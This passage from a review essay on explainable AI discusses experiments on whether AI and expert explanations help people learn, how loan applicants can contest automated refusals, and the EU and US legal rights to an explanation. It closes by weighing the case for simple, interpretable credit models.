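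The judges preferred the new explanations to those a language model wrote without the translation step. They also scored the new method's explanations of the Island Game above the handmade ones from the earlier research. The handmade explanations had improved people's play in two-move positions, but nobody had tested the new ones on players.

The trial with people used only the circuit explanations. After excluding six people who took too long, the researchers had 144 participants. Forty studied examples with feedback, 62 also got explanations from the language models, and 42 got short explanations by an expert. All then chose tests for circuits and for two similar problems: finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. In the comparisons the researchers had registered in advance, the three groups did not differ significantly on any of the problems (p = 0.32,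 0.85 and 0.41).

The researchers then looked separately at the 56 people who had done better on the first trial. On circuits, those with the expert's explanations scored about one standard deviation higher than those with only examples, a large difference. The language models' explanations gave no detectable advantage over examples alone (p = 0.75). The result for the expert's explanations is promising for short explanations, but the researchers looked for it after the main comparisons had failed, and one trial measures ability only roughly, so another experiment would have to confirm it.

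The expert used 38 words to tell readers to compare the two groups that each test would create and pick the test whose smaller group is largest. The language model used more than 300 words to introduce a "Test Point Evaluator", a "Circuit Divider", a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder", and to explain how to use them. Each sentence is easy to read, but readers have to learn four names to find out how to choose a test. New names also slowed people down in the experiments with rules about aliens.

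The judges had instructions to consider depth, creativity and level of detail, so their preference for long texts isn't surprising. They could also miss errors. The three judges gave 8, 6 and 9 out of 10 to an explanation whose method fails for many circuits. The models, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and a current model could easily write a good 38-word explanation if asked. A developer who relies on a model's scores would still need to check that they predict what people learn.

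Ai and colleagues explain the result with the cognitive window, since reading the long texts may have taken more effort than the task itself. That is plausible, but the window as they originally defined it can't explain the difference between the two texts, because its limits depend on the program's rules, which were the same for both. The theory would have to include the effort of reading to cover this case. Under the original definition, too much material should also do harm, but the long explanations had no measurable effect.

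### Learning from advice

People usually see an AI's explanations while doing a task rather than in a lesson. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether people learn from explanations they see this way. Participants looked at two meals and chose the one with more of a given nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados contain a lot of fat. Participants answered three questions on each fact, one before any help, one with help, and one afterwards.

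The researchers tried three kinds of help from a simulated AI:

- In the first experiment, with 251 people, the AI recommended a meal and explained why. People chose better with this help, but learned no more than people who only found out whether they were right.
- In the second, with 268 people, participants made their own choice before they saw the recommendation and the explanation. They made better final choices, but again did not learn.
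- In the third, with 221 people, they saw the explanation without a recommendation. They chose better and also learned. A repeat with 300 people gave the same result.

Gajos and Mamykina think that people given a recommendation can act on it without thinking about the explanation. Someone given only an explanation, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, has to find the avocado and draw the conclusion themselves. The researchers compare this with a navigation study in which people found their way equally well with and without arrows on a map, but learned more about the area without them.

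The three experiments didn't measure how hard people thought, so any conclusion about their effort is inferred from who learned. Each experiment compared one kind of help with no AI, and none compared the three kinds directly. The simulated AI was always right, although participants were told it might not be. With a real system, some of them would have learned false facts. But the explanations were short and plain in all three experiments, so poor readability can't be why people failed to learn in the first two.

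A pair of experiments on cancer diagnosis complicates this account, because people learned even though the AI gave them its answer. In He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, 576 medical trainees in China learned to tell malignant from benign lung nodules on CT scans. They attended a lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten cases, and then judged 30 new scans, half of them malignant. In the first experiment, the AI used in some of the workshops outlined the nodule, estimated the probability of cancer and listed seven features, such as the nodule's volume and composition. In the second, one group's workshop showed only the outline and the probability. Another group had an ordinary workshop and then the full AI for the first 15 scans. The table shows how accurately trainees judged scans without any AI:

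| Earlier help from the AI | Without that help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Outline, probability and features in the workshop | 67.8% | 71.0% |
| Outline and probability in the workshop | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| Outline, probability and features for the first 15 scans | 77.8% | 87.7% |

All three differences were statistically significant. The second row is the most surprising, because those trainees saw where the nodule was and the AI's estimate of how likely it was to be cancer, but no list of features explaining that estimate. They apparently worked out for themselves what dangerous nodules look like.

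He and colleagues describe the effect of showing only the outline and probability as smaller than that of showing the full list of features, but the gain in accuracy was larger, at 4.7 points compared with 3.2. The two experiments had different participants, and the second counted only the last 15 scans, so the figures don't settle which kind of help is better. The features may have helped in another way, because trainees who had seen them were better at matching their confidence to their accuracy, while those who had seen only the outline and probability were not.

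Several things could explain why these trainees learned from an AI's answers and the people choosing meals didn't. The AI gave only a probability of cancer, so the trainees still had to make the diagnosis themselves. The outline may also have taught them where to look, which is hard for a beginner. They may have been more motivated, since they were training for a medical career and the best 3 per cent won a prize. The AI was also right about 25 of the 30 scans, so its answers were a good but imperfect guide.

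### Readability as a cause of learning

Readability alone is not enough to make people learn, since what people learned from the plain sentences about avocados depended on whether a recommendation came with them. People can also learn without any explanation in words, as the trainees who saw only outlines and probabilities did. In these cases, the people who learned had something useful to work with and a reason to work with it.

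Readability probably still matters when difficult wording keeps people from understanding the content, as in the lung disease passage that Gemini simplified. None of the learning experiments tested this directly by giving people the same content in easier and harder language and measuring what they could do later without the text. The circuit trial came closest, but its two kinds of text also differed in length, structure and vocabulary.

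Learners also need to find out whether an explanation led them to the right answer. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI. Only ten told participants the correct answers as they went along. When people got explanations without this feedback, they and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no benefit. These comparisons are between different studies, and they measure joint performance rather than what people could later do by themselves. Still, feedback could plausibly help people learn which explanations to trust.

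A lender could use these findings to train its staff. It could show trainees an applicant's record and the factors that most affected the model's score, hide the score itself, and have them decide whether to lend. Feedback would be harder to arrange, because it can take years to find out whether a borrower repays, and the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

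## Whether readers can judge and contest a decision

Unlike a trainee, a refused applicant has little reason to learn how to assess loans. They want to know whether the lender made a mistake, whether the refusal was fair, whether they can get it reversed, and how to get the loan next time. The third step of the argument assumes that understanding how the model reached its result is enough to answer all of these questions.

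*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes three purposes of explanations. Justification concerns whether a lender should be using the model at all. Recourse is about changing a future decision, and contestability is about reversing a past one. To contest a decision, a person needs information that gives them grounds to demand that the lender revoke it. According to Huang and Grote, this information must show a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, but it doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong.

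### Four questions about one refusal

Suppose that the lender writes, truthfully, "We refused your loan mainly because you missed two payments." The table shows how far this gets the applicant:

| The applicant's question | What they can learn from the letter | What else they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Did the lender record something wrongly? | Whether "two missed payments" is correct | The income and debt figures that the lender used |
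| What would get me the loan? | That missed payments count against them | A counterfactual, or the weights and the required score |
| Is the penalty for a missed payment justified? | Nothing | The repayment records of past borrowers |
| Did the lender treat other people the same way? | Nothing | Its decisions about other applicants |

A readable reason is most useful for the first question. Someone who has never missed a payment can see the mistake at once. But the mistake that changed the decision may not be in the main reason. If the lender recorded debt of 35 per cent when the true figure was 12, the correct score is 40 + 25 − 4.8 − 10 = 50.2, which is enough for the loan. The letter doesn't mention debt because it was only a minor reason for the refusal.

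Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, list some ways errors in personal data arise. A credit history may contain duplicate entries, or a lender may find court records for someone else with the same name. Applicants usually know only the data they entered themselves, so the researchers want decision-makers to show people the personal information they used.

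An applicant who wants to succeed next time needs to know about things they can change, while one who suspects discrimination needs to know about things they can't easily change, such as race, sex and age. Huang and Grote conclude that no single counterfactual, a statement of what would have changed the decision, will serve both purposes. In their example, an employer rejects a man called Kenji, who would have got the job if he had one more year of experience or if he were white. The employer could truthfully mention only the experience, and Kenji might spend a year gaining it without realizing he had grounds for a complaint.

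It would be hard to give people every counterfactual they might need. Huang and Grote point out that a model might still reject someone if they were white, or if they were a man, but accept them if they were a white man. With ten such characteristics and one alternative for each, an employer would have to check 1,023 combinations.

Even the right counterfactual may not be enough to contest a decision. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who applied for low-skill service jobs and whose personality test results counted against him. His case depended on whether better results would have got him an interview. He also had to show that he did badly because of his bipolar disorder and that the disorder was not relevant to the work. Behm had reports from previous jobs to support him, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might not.

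The third question is about justification. The applicant couldn't answer it even with the whole loan equation, because the answer depends on how past borrowers behaved. Huang and Grote would leave this to experts, who can validate and audit the model and assure the public that it meets suitable standards. That makes sense for the statistics, but whether a lender should penalise someone for missing a payment while in hospital is partly a moral question, on which the applicant may have as good a view as the expert.

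Knowing the equation would help with the fourth question, since the weights are the same for everyone. But the equation wouldn't show whether the lender's staff had made exceptions for other people.

### Evidence that could reverse the decision

Freiesleben and colleagues ask when a lender should reverse a refusal by its own standards. They compare what the lender does with what it is trying to do:

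- **Ideal decision:** approve if the applicant would repay.
- **Decision that the facts support:** approve if P(repays | true facts) > threshold.
- **Actual decision:** approve if the model's estimate from the recorded facts > threshold.

The lender can't know the future, so it accepts some mistakes when it sets the threshold. Its decision can also differ from the one the facts support if the recorded facts are wrong or the model estimates the probability badly.

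Common explanations are poor evidence of either problem. Suppose a LIME explanation indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve the applicant's chances. This seems absurd, and if the explanation is accurate enough, the model is indeed wrong about somebody with similar details. But the model might score people who ask for more too high, rather than score this applicant too low. Freiesleben and colleagues prove comparable results for counterfactuals and for "anchors", which are sets of facts that nearly guarantee a particular decision. They argue that because most models make some errors, finding one in a similar case is not enough reason to reverse this refusal.

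It might still be a reason to look at the case again, which is all Huang and Grote require. Freiesleben and colleagues also set aside ethical objections, such as objections to a model's use of race, for which Huang and Grote think a single counterfactual can be enough.

Three other kinds of evidence would make a stronger case. One is a factual error that changes the result when the lender corrects it, as with the debt figure. A lender that rejected this evidence would have to doubt the model it relies on.

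Another is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices, and different choices can lead to models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Imagine that a lender could have trained 100 such models, of which 70 would refuse the applicant and 30 would approve. If the facts support approval, 70 models are wrong, and if they support refusal, 30 are. So a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about this applicant:

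chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share that approve, share that refuse)

This is a good way to identify borderline cases, but it is weaker grounds for an appeal than it may seem. The 30 per cent figure does not depend on which model the lender picked, so it would be the same if the lender had approved the loan. If 70 out of 100 models would refuse an applicant, the decision was close, but that does not show it should have gone the other way.

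The last kind is relevant evidence that the model did not use. A student whom a detection program flags for cheating can produce handwritten notes or earlier drafts. The loan applicant could show that both missed payments happened during a hospital stay. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal model using extra evidence would make no more mistakes on average than it would without it. But a real lender's model has no weight for hospital stays, so the applicant has to persuade a person that the stay matters.

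Both papers also recommend letting people test a limited number of alternative inputs on the model, which may help more than further written explanation. In Chromik and colleagues' lending experiment, people who could try out invented loan requests still predicted the model poorly. But the applicant with the wrong debt figure only needs to enter 12 instead of 35 and see that the answer changes, which doesn't require predicting the model. Huang and Grote only sketch their proposal, and Freiesleben and colleagues support theirs with proofs rather than tests on applicants, so we don't yet know whether people would choose useful inputs to test.

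### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Sometimes the reader of an explanation makes the decision, as when a loan officer gets advice from a model. A good explanation should help the officer accept the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, is an influential test of whether explanations help people use an AI's advice. Participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, and didn't improve their combined results with the AI.

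Accuracy figures alone can hide this problem. Suppose that an officer judges 100 applications and the model is right about 80 of them. Whenever the officer rejects the model's advice, they do the opposite:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 of 80 (75%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 70 |
| With explanations | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 74 |

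The officer makes four more correct decisions with explanations, but no longer distinguishes good advice from bad. The officer would have made 80 correct decisions by accepting all the advice.

Later evidence isn't much more encouraging. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 370 results on AI-assisted decisions, about half of them with explanations. It found that explanations did not significantly improve people's decisions. This average could include some explanations that help and others that do harm, and it doesn't show whether a particular task left any room for improvement.

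Guo and colleagues propose a method for finding out. A researcher first specifies the possible actions, the facts that the decision-maker doesn't know, and how good or bad each outcome would be. They then estimate three quantities. In an invented example, 60 of 100 loan applicants would repay, and the lender counts every correct decision equally:

1. **Theoretical value.** Approving everyone gives 60 correct decisions. If the best possible use of the applicants' data gives 80, better use of the data could add at most 20.
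2. **Human-complementary value.** If officers already make 70 correct decisions without explanations, at most 10 remain to be gained.
3. **Behavioural value.** If officers who get explanations make 73 correct decisions and a comparable group without them makes 70, the explanations added three.

Three extra correct decisions would be a poor result if 30 were possible, but a decent one if only 10 were. If officers were already making 79 correct decisions, there would be little point in testing explanations on this task.

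Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation can't help a perfectly rational decision-maker who already has the model's inputs and prediction. A SHAP chart, for example, is calculated from the model and the applicant's file, so it contains no further evidence about whether the applicant will repay. It can help a real loan officer only by making the evidence in the file easier to use. A refused applicant, however, hasn't seen the file. If the explanation cites "two missed payments", they may learn for the first time that the file lists them, and they may know that this is false.

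The researchers illustrate the method with a decision about whether to do a biopsy, using hospital records and chest X-rays. They score a biopsy as 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and no biopsy as 0.5. Ideal use of the patients' data would raise the average score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without the data. They measure how much of this gain a doctor could get from an explanation alone. Similar past cases contain more useful information than SHAP or LIME, but all the explanations fall far short of 0.12, so a doctor would still need to examine the patient's data.

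The method requires a true answer to compare decisions with, such as whether a patient has a disease. It is much harder to apply when an applicant asks whether a refusal was fair.

### What the law requires

European law links explanations to the ability to contest a decision. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Article 12(1) requires that information to be concise, intelligible and in plain language. Under Article 22(3), people can ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

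In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the leading case on what this means, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment of 27 February 2025, the company that made the assessment had to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer could understand which of her data it had used and how. Neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation.

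The word "actually" means that a plain and plausible letter isn't enough if it misdescribes the decision. The Court also suggests it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. But "With an income of 68,000, you would have qualified" probably wouldn't meet the Court's standard by itself, because it doesn't tell the applicant that the lender used their debt and missed payments.

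A company can't refuse to explain a decision just by calling its model a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see.

Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, gives borrowers further rights when their credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. They can ask for a review and for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision. Górski (2026) notes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that these rights have a lower threshold than the GDPR's, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing, although the Court reads that phrase broadly.

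*Article 86* of the AI Act, published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives people a more general right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

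It is less clear when people can start using this right. According to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027, so a company could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain before then. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the changes partly to delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight.

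Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides that right. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC calls for official guidelines on how the laws fit together. It also wants companies to provide explanations without being asked, and argues that an explanation should give people enough information to recognise a possible breach of the law and complain about it.

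People in the United States have no general right to an explanation of a decision, but they have long had one when refused credit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Under section 1002.9(b)(2) of Regulation B, lenders can't tell applicants only that they didn't reach the qualifying score. In 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that lenders couldn't avoid this duty by claiming that their models were too complex to explain. It withdrew those statements on 12 May 2025, but the duty remains. Colorado will require explanations for a wider range of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027.

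### Whether technical explanations satisfy the law

Górski argues that technical explanations of credit scores are often a "regulatory fiction", in which the company formally complies but the customer learns nothing they can use. He cites research in which lawyers were unsure what to make of passages that software had highlighted as important. Some courts have also accepted a model's overall weights as a sufficient explanation. A borrower could then learn that income generally counts for half of the decision, even though credit history was what mattered in their case.

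Górski proposes that lenders instead justify their decisions by giving the facts of the case, the relevant rules and an argument that connects them. He compares this to a court judgment. Judges aren't expected to explain which neurons fired in their brains, but they also can't just say that an expert witness decided the case.

An argument justifying the decision would be more useful to most borrowers than a table of weights, but if it didn't match how the model reached the decision, borrowers would contest the wrong reasons. The justification has to be accurate as well as convincing, which the Court's phrase "actually applied" also implies.

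*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) is more optimistic about technical methods. It matches their properties to the AI Act's requirements and ranks them by their potential for compliance. It also points out that legal explanations needn't be fully personalised and may address an "average" patient or customer. That standard is reasonable for a company with thousands of customers, but it means a lender could comply with the law even if a particular applicant didn't understand the letter.

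Freiesleben and colleagues say that decision-makers who provide only the usual XAI explanations shouldn't count as having made an adequate effort to comply with the GDPR. They say the regulation arguably also gives people a right to test alternative inputs and learn how uncertain the decision was. The Court's press release on Dun & Bradstreet doesn't go that far.

### Developers who write for lay readers

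Developers may not be good at writing explanations that meet these standards. In *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors*, Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues (2025) asked 124 participants in a graduate course to write such explanations for an imaginary smartphone device. Nurses or volunteers would use the device to screen people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Most of the participants had some work experience as software engineers or data scientists.

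The participants all had about eight hours and a policy that called for clear and accessible explanations in plain language. About half had a version that also included a detailed list of requirements, such as an eighth-grade reading level for untrained users. The researchers judged only 2 per cent of the explanations clear and accessible to non-technical users, and the detailed policy made no significant difference.

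Nearly all participants (98 per cent) highlighted parts of the eye image, often without explaining how to read the highlighting. Most also included a technical measure of accuracy called Cohen's kappa, although 48 per cent of participants named patients among their intended readers. Many were confident that they had met the plain-language requirement, but none supported this with a readability score or similar test.

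One of the clearer explanations compared the tool to "a helpful friend who sorts out pictures". This is easy to read but does not help a patient decide whether to see a doctor. The researchers had expected a good explanation to include what the rating meant, a warning that it might be wrong, and guidance on deciding what to do next.

The 2 per cent figure is the researchers' own judgement, since no patients or nurses read the explanations. The researchers acknowledge that they knew much more about the subject than the participants and may have judged the explanations more strictly than ordinary users would. The course had also taught mainly technical methods and nothing about talking to patients. A company with experienced writers and access to patients should do better, but the results suggest that a law or policy that only demands plain language won't achieve much.

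### What explainability requires beyond readability

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separated these requirements in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021):

- **Explanation:** the system provides evidence or reasons for its results.
- **Meaningful:** the intended readers can understand them.
- **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect how the system reached the result.
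- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and when it is sufficiently confident in its result.

Readability helps meet only the second principle. "You were refused mainly because of your debt" is easy to understand but fails the third, which other researchers call faithfulness. The fourth would matter if someone with an income of 400,000 applied to a lender whose past borrowers all earned less than 150,000. With debt of 35 per cent and two missed payments, that applicant would score 216. The lender could explain the score clearly and correctly but would have no evidence that the equation works for people with incomes that high.

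A system could follow all four principles and still leave the applicant with no way to contest a decision. To contest it, the applicant also needs to see the recorded data and to reach someone with the authority to consider new evidence and change the result, neither of which a better-worded explanation can provide.

### The case for simple models

Rudin proposes avoiding the need for a separate explanation. She argues that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well, and that such a model often exists when the data consist of meaningful features. Like Freiesleben and colleagues' argument about conflicting models, her reasoning relies on the fact that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. When they do, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple.

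She also worries about errors in the inputs, especially for a tool with as many factors as COMPAS. If each of 130 entries has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three entries. A person can also check three entries in a minute.

With a simple model, the lender's letter could be complete as well as readable:

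> Everyone starts with 40 points. Your income of 50,000 added 25, your debt of 35 per cent took off 14, and your two missed payments took off 10. Your total is 41, and we require 50. If any of these figures is wrong, or if there is something else we should know, you can ask a member of staff to review the decision.

The applicant can check every fact and recalculate the score, and the lender can't quietly leave out an inconvenient reason. No lender could write a letter this short and complete about a model with thousands of interacting parts.

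Others think an explanation is good enough if it suits its purpose, even if the model stays opaque. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations partly because these don't require revealing the model's internal workings. Huang and Grote note that developers establish a model's reliability by testing its predictions, which doesn't require understanding how the model works. They also describe critics who think demanding full transparency would hold algorithms to a higher standard than ordinary institutions, which rarely explain every consideration behind a decision.

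Górski points out that people usually need some skill to follow even an interpretable model. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see a simple model's weights were often worse at correcting its errors. A simple model may also be much less accurate for some tasks, such as finding tumours in images, where a patient would reasonably prefer a correct diagnosis to one they could recalculate.

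The case for a simple model seems strong for loans. Lenders already work with named features such as income and debt, and Chi and Birbil's scorecard needed only five features. A lender that wants to use a more complicated model should at least have to show that it predicts repayment better, and by enough to make up for applicants no longer being able to check the result. With either kind of model, someone who can see the repayment records still has to judge whether a missed payment should take five points off an applicant's score.
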